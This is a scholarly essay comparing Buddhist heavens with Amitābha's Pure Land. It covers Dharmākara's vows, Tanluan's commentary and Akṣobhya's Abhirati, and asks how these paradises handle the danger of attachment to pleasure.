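Another discourse in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya* explains how a god might recover what he learned as a human. A monk memorises and recites the teachings, thinks about them and understands them well, but he dies confused and is reborn among the gods. There, happy gods may recite passages to him, although some translators take the line to mean that the passages come back to him in his happiness. Otherwise he may hear a monk who has travelled to heaven by supernormal power, a god who teaches the others, or an old companion who reminds him that they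 once lived the monastic life together. The Buddha compares him to a man who knows the sound of a drum and recognises it when he hears one on the road. His memory is slow to return, but he then makes rapid progress.

This is encouraging for monks, but everything depends on the earlier study. A god who had never heard a drum would not recognise one.

Human teachers apparently visited often. In the most famous visit, the Buddha goes up to the heaven of the Thirty-three to teach his mother, who had died soon after his birth. He preaches the Abhidhamma without a break to her and the assembled gods. Jenkins, citing the Pali commentator Buddhaghosa, says that eighty million of them reach the first stage of awakening. He also quotes John Strong, a historian of Buddhism, who says that the Buddha's presence made the place "a sort of supernatural monastery", though the Buddha returned to earth afterwards.

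The gods also teach one another. Hatthaka, a lay teacher who had a large following on earth, now teaches as a god in a Brahmā world, one of the lower heavens of the form sphere. The Thirty-three have a hall for listening to the teaching and also use it for dancing. In the story of Sakka's visit, a celestial woman named Sūriyavacchasā says she has never seen the Buddha but heard about him while she was dancing there.

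A goddess may also be shocked by the sight of her own former body. The courtesan Sirimā learned from the Buddha and became a stream-enterer during her human life, then died young and became chief queen in the Yāma heaven. The Buddha prevented her cremation to cure a young monk of his love for her, and asked who would pay for her now. Sirimā came down with 500 other gods to look at the rotting corpse and became a non-returner while a goddess.

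### The Pure Abodes

The Pure Abodes, the five heavens at the top of the form sphere reserved for non-returners, are the clearest exception to the charge against heaven. Anālayo (2018), in *An Ekottarika-āgama Discourse Without Parallels*, says that they offer ideal conditions for finishing the path because the residents have no sensual desire or aversion left. But the residents must already be free of both to be admitted, so the Pure Abodes do not show that a heaven can free people from them.

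They can also take a very long time to finish. When Śākyamuni visits these heavens in one early discourse, thousands of gods tell him they are there because of a human life spent practising under Vipassī, a buddha who lived ninety-one aeons earlier. Thousands more credit a human life under Śākyamuni himself.

Anālayo suggests that the Pure Abodes may have been a precedent for the Pure Land. His main evidence is a discourse in the *Majjhima Nikāya* about rebirth by aspiration. A monk with faith, virtue, learning, renunciation and wisdom hears that certain gods are long-lived, beautiful and happy. He fixes his mind on joining them and is reborn among them after death. The Pure Abodes are among the possible destinations. In another discourse from the same collection, the Buddha promises heaven to everyone with enough faith in him and love for him.

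The Chinese discourse named in Anālayo's title adds less. It lists heaven, human birth and "the path to Nirvāṇa" as three good outcomes for a monk who contemplates impermanence. The Chinese verb can mean either that these arise or that the monk is born into them. If he is born on the path to nirvana, the Pure Abodes would be the obvious place. However, Anālayo prefers "arise" and considers the two Pali discourses better evidence.

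Monks who aspired to live in an ideal place for practice, and followers whose love for the Buddha took them to heaven, resemble later devotees of Amitābha. Anālayo claims only that one idea might have grown out of the other, and the resemblance does not prove that it did. The Pure Abodes are also much harder to enter. People are reborn there only after they have reached the third stage of awakening, whereas Pure Land Buddhists hope to be reborn in Amitābha's land long before that.

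### How the Buddha recommended heaven

The Buddha often taught newcomers in a fixed order that scholars call the graduated instruction. Kovilo (2025), in *Heavens & Hells Lessons of the Mind & Buddhist Cosmos*, lists the steps as giving, virtue, the heavens, the drawbacks of sensual pleasure, and the advantages of renunciation. Once the listener's mind was receptive and confident, the Buddha taught the four truths, which could lead to stream-entry. Jenkins cites this instruction as evidence that talk of heaven was a normal part of the path.

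The Buddha did praise heaven, but he described its drawbacks immediately afterwards. The Pali commentators compare him to a man who decorates an elephant and then cuts off its trunk. Listeners first learn that good deeds bring results worth having, and then that even these results are not good enough. The Buddha used the nymphs in much the same way with Nanda.

The Buddha's advice on counselling a dying lay follower has a similar structure. The visitor asks the dying person to let go of family worries, then to turn from human pleasures to the lowest heaven, and from each heaven to a better one, up to the Brahmā world. Finally, the visitor says that even the Brahmā world is impermanent and directs the person towards nirvana. Jenkins reasons that few patients were ready for nirvana, so in practice the exercise sent them to the best heaven they could reach. He still regards the last step as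 essential, since without it they might later fall into hell.

Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's two chief disciples, once left out the last step when he taught a dying brahmin. Because brahmins are devoted to the Brahmā world, he taught the man only how to get there. The man was reborn there, and the Buddha criticised Sāriputta for stopping at an inferior goal.

The Buddha is harsher still in a short discourse to monks in the *Aṅguttara Nikāya*. He asks how they would feel if wanderers from other sects asked whether they were practising to be reborn in heaven. They agree that they would be repelled, ashamed and disgusted. The Buddha replies that if they are disgusted by heavenly lifespan, beauty, happiness, glory and power, they should be far more disgusted by their own misconduct. He is arguing against misconduct, and he takes the monks' contempt for heaven for granted.

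Jenkins can accommodate this, since he agrees that heaven is a mistake as a final goal and defends it only as a place to continue practising. But his distinction does not fully resolve the difficulty. In the discourse on rebirth by aspiration, the monk is attracted by heaven's long life, beauty and happiness. That discourse is also for monks, so a difference of audience cannot explain the conflict. It does end with a monk who aspires to destroy the last defilements and is reborn nowhere. The compilers apparently thought it acceptable for a monk to want heaven, but better not to want it.

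Later monks also hoped to be reborn in a heaven. The best-known example is Buddhaghosa, who wrote the *Visuddhimagga*, the standard Theravāda manual of practice, in the fifth century. In verses at the end, the writer hopes to be reborn among the Thirty-three and, in his last life, to meet the next buddha and complete the path. The verses appear only in Sinhalese copies, so somebody else may have added them. The writer also asks to be a stream-enterer in that heaven and to have no attachment to its pleasures, evidently because he saw them as a danger.

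In a fifteenth-century Burmese legend, which Jenkins also discusses, Buddhaghosa was a god before his human birth. Sakka and a senior monk asked him to go down to earth because Buddhism needed a translator. He did not share the view that human birth is a good destination. He objected that human life involved too much suffering and that he would rather move to a higher heaven, but he eventually agreed to go.

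### Training, teachers and surroundings

The story of Sakka's visit includes something close to a controlled comparison. Three monks had kept their precepts under the Buddha but were reborn as gandhabbas, the musicians of the lowest heaven. While performing for the Thirty-three, they met Gopaka, a son of Sakka who had been a laywoman in his previous life and had kept only five precepts. Gopaka rebuked them by asking how carefully they had listened to the Buddha. This brought two of them to their senses. They attained the first jhāna on the spot and were later reborn in a Brahmā heaven, while the third went on enjoying himself.

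All three had the same teacher, lived in the same heaven and heard the same rebuke, so none of this explains why one stayed behind. According to the commentary, they had been gandhabbas in many earlier lives and still liked that existence, but this too applies to all three. The story gives no reason, though perhaps that one had trained less well or was more attached to pleasure. Maurice Walshe, who translated the discourse, concluded that awakening is almost impossible for gods. Jenkins answers that Sakka and 80,000 others awaken a few pages later. Their success weakens Walshe's claim, but they had the Buddha in front of them, which is unusual for gods.

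Prior training seems to matter most. It lets a forgetful god recognise the teaching, and a stage of awakening reached in a human life prevents a fall into the miserable realms. Attachment weakens at the later stages. Bhūjatī, the wife of King Vessavaṇa, had reached the second stage of awakening, that of the once-returner, and lived in the lowest heaven. She found its pleasures disagreeable and spent her time honouring the Buddha with her palms joined above her head. Sakka, who was only at the first stage, still enjoyed the pleasures of his heaven.

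A teacher matters more to gods who arrive without this training, and Sakka needed one to begin. The realm a god is born into limits how much either training or a teacher can help him. The lower heavens only distract him, but higher ones may deprive him of a body, of awareness or, if Vasubandhu is right, of the pain that would make him start practising.

The charge therefore holds against heaven as a place to begin practising. An ordinary god with no training is unlikely to start unless something alarms him or somebody comes to teach him, and neither the heaven nor his merit guarantees that either will happen before he dies. The Pure Abodes avoid this problem because only people already advanced in practice are born there. A world that also admitted beginners would need a teacher who stayed and some way of keeping its residents from falling back.

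## Planning a better world: Dharmākara's survey and vows

At the start of the *Larger Sutra*, Dharmākara wants to make such a world but does not know how. In *The Sutra on the Buddha of Immeasurable Life*, an English translation of the standard Chinese text, Śākyamuni tells Ānanda about a king who lived countless aeons ago. The king heard a buddha named Lokeśvararāja teach, gave up his throne and became the monk Dharmākara. He praises Lokeśvararāja in verse and resolves to become his equal. He says that his land will be the finest of all and will resemble nirvana, and that everyone who reaches it will live in peace and happiness.

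### The survey

Dharmākara asks how to establish a buddha-field with countless excellent qualities chosen from other fields. Lokeśvararāja replies that Dharmākara ought to know this himself. Dharmākara says it is beyond him and asks to hear how all the buddhas established their pure lands. Lokeśvararāja encourages him with an analogy in which someone bails out the ocean with a pail, reaches the bottom after many aeons and finds the treasure there.

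He then describes 210 koṭis of buddha-fields and shows them all to Dharmākara. A koṭi is usually ten million, so this is about 2.1 billion fields. The description covers the good and bad qualities of the gods and humans who live there, and the coarse and fine features of the places. Dharmākara therefore sees failures as well as successes, and can compare the residents of each land with their surroundings.

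Dharmākara thinks for five kalpas, or aeons, about what he has seen. Ānanda interrupts to ask how long Lokeśvararāja lived, and Śākyamuni answers forty-two kalpas. This explains how Dharmākara could spend five kalpas thinking and still have a teacher to report to. In the Sanskrit text, by contrast, Lokeśvararāja tutors Dharmākara for a million years on what a buddha-field should contain, according to Nattier's *The Realm of Aksobhya* (2000).

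Nattier also explains why Mahāyāna Buddhists needed so many buddha-fields. A bodhisattva has to acquire immense merit, and many Buddhists believed that the merit of a gift depends on the virtue of its recipient. The best recipient is a buddha, so a bodhisattva should serve as many buddhas as possible. But a world can have only one buddha at a time, and anyone who wanted to become the buddha of our world would have to wait behind Maitreya, who is not due for about five and a half billion years. Nattier compares this to a crowded job market. Other worlds gave bodhisattvas more buddhas to serve and more places to become buddhas. On this account, the pure lands did not begin as a concession to lay people who found practice too hard. The theory is plausible, but no text survives from the period when the idea first arose.

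### The form of a vow

Dharmākara returns to Lokeśvararāja and recites forty-eight vows. In the first, he says that if his land contains a hell, hungry ghosts or animals when he attains buddhahood, "may I not attain the perfect enlightenment." The other forty-seven vows end in the same way.

In each vow, Dharmākara says he will not become a buddha if his land lacks a certain feature. So if he does become one, his land must have that feature. Śākyamuni later tells Ānanda that Dharmākara has already become a buddha. A believer can therefore infer that the land has every feature he promised, without having seen any of them. The inference is valid, but it depends on Śākyamuni's report being true and on the vows being binding.

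The wording is slightly odd, because Dharmākara seems to ask not to attain buddhahood at the moment when he has attained it. He most likely means that he will not accept buddhahood until the land meets his conditions, so he cannot awaken first and complete the land later. The land must also meet every condition, so he would be disqualified if people fell from it into hell, however beautiful it was.

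In the verses that follow, he adds that he should not awaken if he fails to save the destitute and afflicted everywhere. He then asks the worlds to shake if his vows will succeed. The earth shakes, flowers fall, and a voice from the sky declares that he will awaken. Nattier distinguishes a vow, which is a promise, from an "act of truth", in which someone states a fact and asks nature to confirm it. Dharmākara's final request looks like an act of truth, since the earthquake lets his audience be sure that he will fulfil his vows.

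Dharmākara then practises for uncountable aeons. In some lives he is a king, the lord of one of the six sense-pleasure heavens, or even a Brahmā. He holds a position like Sakka's but apparently does not share Sakka's interest in towers and nymphs.

### What the vows provide

The table sorts the vows by what they do. Some would fit in more than one row.

| Function | Vows | What Dharmākara promises |
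|---|---|---|
| Excluding harms | 1, 10, 16 | No hells, hungry ghosts or animals; no attachment to the body; no one even hears of evil acts |
| Bodies and powers | 3–9, 15, 21, 26 | Golden bodies of equal beauty, memory of past lives, supernormal sight and hearing, knowledge of others' thoughts, instant travel, and lives as long as residents wish |
| Surroundings and comfort | 27, 28, 31, 32, 38–40 | Splendid buildings and trees, clothes that need no sewing or washing, and the happiness of a monk without passions |
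| Teaching | 12–14, 25, 29, 30, 46 | A buddha of limitless light and life, countless disciples, any teaching that bodhisattvas wish to hear, and the ability to teach others |
| Admission | 17–20 | Buddhas everywhere praise his name, and people who aspire to the land are born there |
| Security | 2, 11, 22, 47, 48 | No return to the miserable realms, certainty of nirvana, and non-retrogression for bodhisattvas elsewhere who hear his name |
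| Service to others | 23, 24, 33–37, 41–45 | Residents make offerings to buddhas in other worlds, and beings in those worlds benefit from his light and name |

The two oldest translations have only half as many vows, so this may not be the original plan.

Several vows would prevent failures that occur in the heavens. Everyone in Dharmākara's land remembers an enormous number of past lives, so nobody there could repeat Baka's mistake. The bodhisattvas can take whatever offerings they want to countless buddhas in the time it takes to eat a meal, so they need no disguise like Sakka's to find a worthy recipient. Amitābha's life has no limit, so their teacher does not leave. Śākyamuni does not mention these stories when he recites the vows, so the composers may not have had them in mind. Still, the vows address heedlessness with more than warnings to residents.

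None of the vows provides the pain that Vasubandhu thought a person needed to begin practising. This would be a serious omission on his account of the heavens.

Only seven vows deal mainly with surroundings and comfort, and several of those have a further purpose. The ground reflects other worlds like a mirror, and bodhisattvas can see other buddha-fields in the jewelled trees. The land's scents spread to other worlds and encourage bodhisattvas there to practise. Twelve of the forty-eight vows promise benefits to beings outside the land, and eleven of those benefits come from hearing Amitābha's name. A heaven offers outsiders nothing comparable, since its comforts are for the gods who live there.

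### Vasubandhu's twenty-nine adornments

Buddhists later rearranged the features of the land for use in meditation. The main example is the *Discourse on the Pure Land*, a short work of verse and prose attributed to Vasubandhu. It lists twenty-nine "adornments": seventeen of the land, eight of Amitābha and four of the bodhisattvas who live with him. The practitioner worships Amitābha, praises him, aspires to be born in his land, contemplates these adornments and directs the resulting merit towards the good of all beings. In one verse the author says that nobody who encounters the power of Amitābha's vow does so in vain.

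If Vasubandhu wrote both the *Discourse* and the *Abhidharmakośa*, he praised uninterrupted pleasure in the first and argued in the second that the absence of pain stops practice. He could have held both views if he thought Amitābha's presence allowed practice to continue without pain. Keyworth (2026), in *Vasubandhu 世親 (ca. 320–400 CE) as a Putative Pure Land Patriarch*, warns against treating him as an exclusive devotee of Amitābha. Vasubandhu wrote in several fields, and Bodhiruci, who translated the *Discourse* into Chinese in the early sixth century, also translated a commentary on the *Lotus Sutra* attributed to him. The image of Vasubandhu as a Pure Land master owes much to later Japanese Buddhists. Shinran (1173–1263), whom the Shin school regards as its founder, took half of his name from Vasubandhu and half from Tanluan, the Chinese commentator on the *Discourse*.

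### Tanluan's reasons

In his *Commentary on the Treatise on the Sutra of the Buddha* (published in English in 2020), Tanluan (476–542) asks why Dharmākara wanted each adornment. He usually answers by describing a fault that Dharmākara saw in "a certain land" and then the vow Dharmākara made in response. Tanluan words these vows himself, and they do not correspond one to one with the forty-eight vows.

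Tanluan's commentary suggests that he did not help Bodhiruci translate the *Discourse*, although Keyworth thinks he probably did. In it, Tanluan dislikes the comparison of the land's soft jewels to grass, and says he might have translated the line differently if he had taken part.

The first fault is rebirth itself, in the heavens as well as the lower realms. Dharmākara sees beings going round the three spheres like an inchworm moving in circles or a silkworm shutting itself in a cocoon. Tanluan admits that some of them have more pleasure and longer lives, but regards the differences as slight. The new land must therefore be outside the three spheres. According to a commentary Tanluan quotes, it is not in the sense-pleasure sphere because it is free of desire, not in the form sphere because it has ground to stand on, and not in the formless sphere because it has visible form.

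The other faults are closer to ordinary life. In one land, people differed in quality. They ranked some above others, argued about who was right, and by making such judgements bound themselves to further rebirth. Dharmākara responded with a vow of equality and a light that nothing could outshine. Tanluan illustrates this light with a series of golden objects, each of which makes the one before it look dull. The series includes the gold of each heaven from the Thirty-three to the sixth, and even the sixth heaven's gold looks dull in the light of the Pure Land. The idea may be that small differences between people disappear under the same overwhelming light. More simply, the third and fourth vows give everyone the same golden colour and make nobody uglier than anyone else.

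Family background caused similar trouble. Some nobles had worthless children, and some humble parents had prodigies. Other people's contempt hurt both sets of parents, who felt as if they were holding fire or ice against their chests. Dharmākara vowed that everyone in his land would be born from the Buddha's pure lotus rather than to parents, so they would all have the same origin.

A man-eating demon ruled another land, and its people ate one another. When a wheel-turning king, the ideal monarch of Buddhist legend, returned and stopped his chariot in front of the palace, all their misery ended. Tanluan compares his influence to wind bending a field of grass. But the people were safe only while such a king was there, so Dharmākara vowed that his land would always have a king of the Dharma, the Buddha's teaching, to sustain it.

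Dharmākara also saw people whose fortunes changed without warning. An official might have the emperor's favour in the morning and face the executioner's axe in the evening. A child abandoned in the grass might grow up to sit at the head of a banquet. Tanluan includes the child's rise as well as the official's fall, which suggests that he objects to instability itself, not only to loss. Dharmākara's answer is unbroken peace and happiness.

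Tanluan even finds fault with buddhas. One bodhisattva sat on grass to awaken, as Śākyamuni did, and the humans and gods who watched him did not develop the deepest faith, so Dharmākara chose a jewelled lotus throne. Tanluan also thinks Śākyamuni's halo was too much like that of an ordinary great man to stop his rivals from turning against him. He treats simple surroundings, which Buddhists often admire as a sign of renunciation, as a weakness in a teacher who has to convince people.

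His least attractive example concerns contempt for women and disabled people. In one land people slandered women as flirts and mocked a mute person for using sign language, so Dharmākara vowed that his own land would have no women or disabled people, nor even words for insulting them. He had dealt with family background in much the same way, by removing a difference that people despised. But here the remedy takes away the victims' womanhood or disability, although the fault lay with those who mocked them. Similarly, under the thirty-fifth vow of the *Larger Sutra*, women who hear Amitābha's name and wish to stop being women will not be born as women again, which is an answer only for someone who already thinks being a woman is a misfortune.

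The same verse of the *Discourse* excludes people of the "two vehicles", who aim to become arahants or solitary buddhas instead of buddhas who teach. This appears to contradict the fourteenth vow, in which Dharmākara promises countless disciples who aim to become arahants. Tanluan replies that these disciples come to the land from elsewhere, just as fruit shops in Luoyang sell oranges although orange trees do not grow north of the Yangzi. Amitābha then leads them to aspire to full buddhahood. The analogy resolves the contradiction, but it appears in neither text.

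Tanluan also supplied most of the faults himself, since Śākyamuni never says in the *Larger Sutra* what was wrong with the lands that Dharmākara saw. Some of Tanluan's illustrations are clearly Chinese, such as his reference to the enmity between the ancient states of Chu and Yue. His account is poor evidence for what the Indian composers intended, but it shows that an early Chinese reader expected even the Pure Land's luxuries to have a reason.

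### Akṣobhya's simpler plan

The monk who became the buddha Akṣobhya made no comparable plan. Nattier compares the *Larger Sutra* with Akṣobhya's scripture, the *Akṣobhyavyūha*, which Lokakṣema translated into Chinese by 186. In the latter, the monk's teacher, a buddha called Great Eyes, tries to discourage him by pointing out that a bodhisattva must bear no malice towards any living being. The monk immediately promises to feel no anger until he awakens, and another monk suggests naming him Akṣobhya, "the unperturbed".

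Most of Akṣobhya's vows are about his own conduct. He vows that in every life he will become a monk, own only three robes, live at the foot of a tree and never lie down. He specifies only one or two details of his future land, Abhirati, and Nattier thinks these are by-products of his promises about himself. The land's pleasant features result from the excellence of his practice, just as a good rebirth results from good deeds.

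The penalty for failure also differs. If Akṣobhya breaks a vow, he will have broken faith with all the buddhas now teaching. Nattier points out that this was a dreadful prospect in India, where the bond between pupil and teacher mattered greatly. This penalty also suits promises about behaviour, which a person can break on any day. Dharmākara instead promises results, so nobody can tell whether he has kept his word until the land exists.

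Abhirati is much more like our world than Sukhāvatī is. It has no hells, animals, hungry ghosts or Mount Sumeru, but it has humans and heavens. A staircase joins the ground to its Heaven of the Thirty-three, and the gods often come down because Akṣobhya lives among the humans. Men and women have children, and mothers give birth without pain. In the Tibetan version, a man who looks at a woman with desire calms down at once and enters deep meditation, and the woman conceives. Even Māra lives there, though he leaves the bodhisattvas alone.

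Life is also easy. Clothes and jewellery grow on trees, food appears when people think of it, and nobody buys or sells. Monks' bowls fill themselves and vanish after the meal. Uttarakuru and the heavens share many of these features, so Nattier defines a pure land by the presence of a buddha.

With Akṣobhya as their teacher, the residents make rapid progress. Crowds become arahants each time he preaches, and those who need four sermons count as slow. The bodhisattvas reach non-retrogression. They cannot become buddhas in Abhirati, which already has one, so they must eventually repeat Akṣobhya's long training and obtain worlds of their own. The scripture describes Abhirati's attractions mainly to encourage them to do so.

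Abhirati is hard to get into. When an unnamed monk says that he would like to be born there, Śākyamuni calls him deluded and tells him that nobody with a lustful mind can go there. People need a great deal of merit and good conduct, much as they do for a heaven. The scripture gives an easier way only near its end, where it promises birth in Abhirati to people who accept, memorise and spread the scripture itself. Many Mahāyāna sutras close with promises of this kind. Abhirati's success may therefore be partly due to the kind of people who get in, as is true of the Pure Abodes.

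Akṣobhya also dies eventually, bringing forth fire from his own body after naming a successor. His teaching lasts for several hundred thousand aeons and then fades because the people of Abhirati lose interest in it. Good surroundings do not prevent a whole world from becoming heedless, as the gods do. Dharmākara's thirteenth vow makes his own life limitless, which removes the death that starts this decline.

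Nattier concludes that the *Larger Sutra* develops ideas already present in the *Akṣobhyavyūha*. In the older view, a few exceptional people should become buddhas and help everyone else become arahants. In the *Larger Sutra*, buddhahood seems to be for everybody, and people enter Amitābha's land mainly through their relationship with him. Nattier also suggests that the vows about the land may have arisen from a misunderstanding of the Sanskrit phrase praṇidhāna-viśeṣa. Where the phrase explains Abhirati's features, it means the "excellence of his vows", but in the *Larger Sutra* it refers to Dharmākara's particular vows. Someone may have heard the older phrase, assumed that Akṣobhya had made a list of promises about his land, and composed one for Amitābha.

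That last step is speculative, and the contrast between the two scriptures was probably less sharp at first. Nattier relies mainly on the late Sanskrit text and the standard Chinese one, but notes that arahants are more prominent in the two oldest translations. Still, the methods clearly differ. Akṣobhya perfects himself, and a good world follows for people who have earned a place in it. Dharmākara also wants to admit people who have not earned one, so he has to plan how they will get in and what will happen to them afterwards.

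## Giving pleasure without attachment

Dharmākara planned a luxurious world. In the *Larger Sutra*, Śākyamuni says that the palaces, clothes, food and incense of Sukhāvatī are like those of the sixth sense-pleasure heaven, whose gods enjoy what others create for them. A single sound from Sukhāvatī's jewelled trees is a thousand koṭis of times better than all the music of that heaven. Pleasures like these made Sakka forget what he had learned, and they ought to have the same effect on the residents of Sukhāvatī. The sutras guard against this by changing the pleasures themselves and by making the surroundings teach.

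### Food, clothes and bodies

In Inagaki and Stewart's version, plates of gold, silver and other precious materials appear at mealtimes, filled with whatever the residents wish for. The residents only see and smell the food, but they feel that they have eaten and are satisfied without becoming attached to the taste. Then everything disappears until the next meal, leaving no food to keep or quarrel over. The gods "corrupted by play" die because they forget to eat, which could not happen to a resident here.

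Clothes also appear as soon as the residents think of them. In the thirty-eighth vow, Dharmākara promises fine robes of the kind that buddhas prescribe and praise, which will never need sewing, bleaching, dyeing or washing. These were a monk's chores, so he probably has monastic robes in mind. If so, the residents get their clothes as easily as gods do but dress more like monks.

The third and fourth vows make every body golden and equally beautiful, and the twenty-first gives everyone the thirty-two physical marks of a great being, which a buddha also has. Śākyamuni later says that the residents all have one form and are called gods or humans only by analogy with other worlds. Elsewhere gods differ from humans in merit, and a god can see that difference in his own body. In Sukhāvatī his neighbours would share every feature he might be proud of.

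Śākyamuni and Ānanda nevertheless use rank to explain how splendid the residents are. A beggar looks wretched beside a king. The king looks like a beggar beside a wheel-turning monarch, who looks like one beside the lord of the Thirty-three. That lord is far inferior to the lord of the sixth heaven, who cannot compare with anyone in Sukhāvatī. The ranking stops there, but the residents still differ in some ways. The light of a disciple who aims to become an arahant reaches one fathom, while a bodhisattva's reaches a hundred yojanas (a yojana is several miles). The houses match the size of their owners' bodies, which suggests that the bodies differ in size. The residents are therefore equal in colour, form and beauty but not in attainment, and one with a small halo might still envy one with a large halo.

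The composers rule out envy separately. In the tenth vow, Dharmākara promises that nobody in his land will have thoughts of self-attachment. Śākyamuni says the bodhisattvas there have no thought of possession, of self and others, or of competition. He compares them to a flock of playful birds because they do not store things.

He then describes how people in our world worry about property. Those who have fields, houses, cattle or servants are anxious about them, and those who have none are unhappy and want them. People who have one thing lack another, and if they ever get everything, they soon lose it to fire, floods, robbers or creditors. Rich and poor therefore suffer in much the same way, and making everyone richer would not help.

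This passage contains the sutra's best explanation of why the residents might not cling to their possessions. Śākyamuni says that property causes worry because people can lose it and never have enough of it. The residents' food comes when they want it and vanishes after use, so it gives them no reason for either worry. But the people of Uttarakuru also have ripe rice without effort and call nothing "mine", and they do not practise, so freedom from possessiveness is not enough to make people practise.

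In the thirty-ninth vow, Dharmākara promises the residents of his land happiness like that of a monk who has exhausted all the passions (an arahant). Elsewhere Śākyamuni compares the touch of the land's breeze to the pleasure of a monk in the "samādhi of extinction", a meditation in which perception and feeling stop. Taken strictly, this comparison makes little sense, because a monk in that state would not feel a breeze. The composers presumably chose it because they knew of nothing calmer. Both comparisons describe the relief of no longer wanting anything, unlike the gods' pleasure, which comes from getting what they want.

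The vow immediately before this one provides robes as soon as the residents desire them, so they still want things. The two vows are compatible if a person can want something without craving it. For example, an arahant who is cold puts on a robe without craving a better one.

### Surroundings that teach

The plainest statement about harmless pleasure is in the seventh-century monk Xuanzang's Chinese version of the *Smaller Sutra*, which Inagaki (2026) translates into English in *The Sutra on Praise of the Pure Land and Protection by Shakyamuni*. In it, heavenly flowers rain down six times each day and night, and they please the mind and the senses but "do not rouse greedy attachment". Kumārajīva's earlier version mentions the flowers without this remark, so either Xuanzang or whoever wrote his Sanskrit text apparently thought readers might worry that such pleasure would lead to attachment.

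The residents give the flowers away, offering them to Amitābha and, every morning, to buddhas in other worlds. Regularly giving away a pleasant thing is a recognisable way to avoid becoming attached to it. Sakka had to leave his heaven to practise this kind of giving.

Flocks of swans, geese, cranes, peacocks and parrots also sing six times each day and night. Their songs cover seven groups of practices, beginning with four kinds of mindfulness and ending with the eightfold path. The groups contain thirty-seven items in all, the standard number of the factors of awakening, so the songs make up a complete course of practice. Residents who hear them become mindful of the Buddha, his teaching and his community. The wind in the jewelled trees and nets has the same effect.

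Śākyamuni explains why the land has birds even though the first vow excludes animals from it. He says that Amitābha created them to spread the teaching, and that they are not beings reborn as animals because of bad karma. This makes them more like musical instruments than pupils or teachers.

In the *Larger Sutra*, people also learn the teaching from the water they bathe in. They can make it rise to their ankles, knees, waists or necks by wishing, and it is as cool or warm as they like. It refreshes the body and washes away mental defilements. Its ripples produce whatever sound a bather wishes to hear, and Śākyamuni's examples include "Buddha", "tranquility", "emptiness and no-self" and "great compassion". Similarly, the forty-sixth vow allows bodhisattvas in the land to hear any teaching they wish without having to look for a teacher. Amitābha also teaches in person, in a jewelled lecture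 hall.

### The same furnishings in heaven

Many of these furnishings of Sukhāvatī also appear in a very long Indian scripture, the *Saddharmasmṛtyupasthāna*, in which the Buddha describes what a meditating monk sees as he surveys the sense-pleasure sphere from the lowest hell to the Yāma heaven. The English version is *The Application of Mindfulness of the Sacred Dharma* (2021), published by 84000, a non-profit that translates Buddhist scriptures. Its introduction cites the scholar Daniel Stuart, who dates the composition to between 150 and 400. An online parallel text, *正法念處經* (2022), sets part of this English version beside Prajñāruci's sixth-century Chinese translation.

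| Furnishing | In the heavens (84000) | In Sukhāvatī (Inagaki and Stewart) |
|---|---|---|
| Trees in the wind | Their leaves play whatever music a goddess wishes for | They sound the teaching, and their scent stops passions from arising |
| Reflections | Mirrors show the goddesses their own bodies | Jewelled trees show bodhisattvas the lands of other buddhas |
| Water | One lake produces drinks, and cups of any shape, at a thought | Ponds change depth and temperature at a wish, and their ripples sound the teaching |
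| Flowers underfoot | They give way under the foot and spring back | They sink four inches and rise again, and the earth swallows them after use |

The flowers underfoot are almost identical, and 84000's translation describes the effect as common to "all perfect abodes". The composers evidently shared ideas about what a perfect place should contain. Wishes also work similarly, since a goddess gets the tune she wants and a bodhisattva gets the teaching he wants. The main difference is what the furnishings draw people's attention to. In the Mirror Forest of the Thirty-three, the goddesses become ten times more excited about their looks, and those who are carried away no longer think that anyone else counts as a woman. They could not compare themselves this way if their bodies were equal. In Sukhāvatī, a bodhisattva who looks into a tree can see other buddhas' lands, and is reminded that there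 is somewhere else to go.

### Why the warning birds fail

Heaven also has teaching birds. Some birds there only entertain, such as one called "crazed by infatuation", which dances when Śakra enjoys himself by his ponds. Others try to warn the gods. In Constant Bliss, a district of the Yāma heaven, a bird whose name means "awakening from passion" addresses gods who are absorbed in one another. It sings that everyone must die and that nobody can stop the Lord of Death, who destroys gods and demons alike. It ends by urging the gods to do good and not be careless.

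The gods carry on as if they had heard nothing. In *正法念處經*, the Buddha explains that this is because the senses are fickle by nature and great pleasure makes them more so, so the gods do not tire of their life and cannot grasp what is true or useful to them. A few may understand, but craving for pleasant things has poisoned them, and they do not keep the warning in mind. The Chinese wording of this last point is slightly different, saying that they notice the truth but do not accept it.

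The gods move on to a lake, where jewelled bees hum a similar message. The bees say that pleasures are like foam and that no fire ever has enough dry wood. The gods ignore them too. The bees do not practise the renunciation they advocate, since males and females frolic together and sip nectar as they hum.

These warnings are accurate, but they only inform the gods. A god has to pay attention to a warning and remember it, and his pleasures have weakened his ability to do both. Moggallāna succeeded with Sakka because he shook the palace and did not rely on words alone. In Sukhāvatī, sounds act on the hearer directly. In Inagaki's translation, beings who hear the music there lose their evil passions, and their good acts multiply. Amitābha's birds also have a different subject. They tell residents how to practise, since beings with limitless lives do not need to hear that death is near.

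A story in 84000's translation suggests that being made by a buddha is not enough to explain why Amitābha's birds succeed. An earlier buddha, Kanakamuni, saw that Saumya, the king of the Yāma heaven, was even more careless than the gods around him. Kanakamuni went there with five thousand disciples, threw mountains into the sky and brought them back, and created gods so magnificent that the real ones would not have seemed even like fireflies beside them. The real gods were ashamed and lost their conceit about their youth, bodies and pleasures. Saumya took off his crown and ornaments and asked how to become free from carelessness.

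Kanakamuni answered by listing what he called nine causes of carelessness, though the numbering is wrong and there are eleven. They include staring at goddesses, keeping bad company, doing too many things at once and believing that pleasures will last. Saumya and 20,000 other gods then became stream-enterers. Before leaving, Kanakamuni created flocks of birds to proclaim verses in the future, when Saumya would be reborn as the next king, Musulundha, and become careless again.

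A bird called "seeing reality" taught Musulundha and his companions in many ways, but they did not understand. He gained faith only after other gods told him the story of Kanakamuni's visit, and he then set out with 80,000 gods to hear Śākyamuni in person. The text does not say whether this bird was one of Kanakamuni's, but Kanakamuni's birds had evidently not kept the gods there careful. The birds in Sukhāvatī have an advantage because their maker is still there. Dharmākara's vows also remove in advance the pride in appearance that Kanakamuni had to break with miracles.

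Kanakamuni's list nevertheless creates a difficulty for Sukhāvatī. Two of his other causes are enjoying groves, pools and lotus ponds, and craving delicious food. People in Sukhāvatī enjoy such groves, pools and ponds, and they have delicious food, though they don't crave it.

### Promise or explanation

A sceptic could say that the composers declare the craving absent without explaining how it was removed. Dharmākara vows that nobody will have thoughts of attachment, and Xuanzang's flowers please people without causing attachment. Any author could improve any heaven in this way. The gods of Constant Bliss, for example, have a drink that gives them all the benefits of drunkenness and none of its bad effects, again with no explanation of how.

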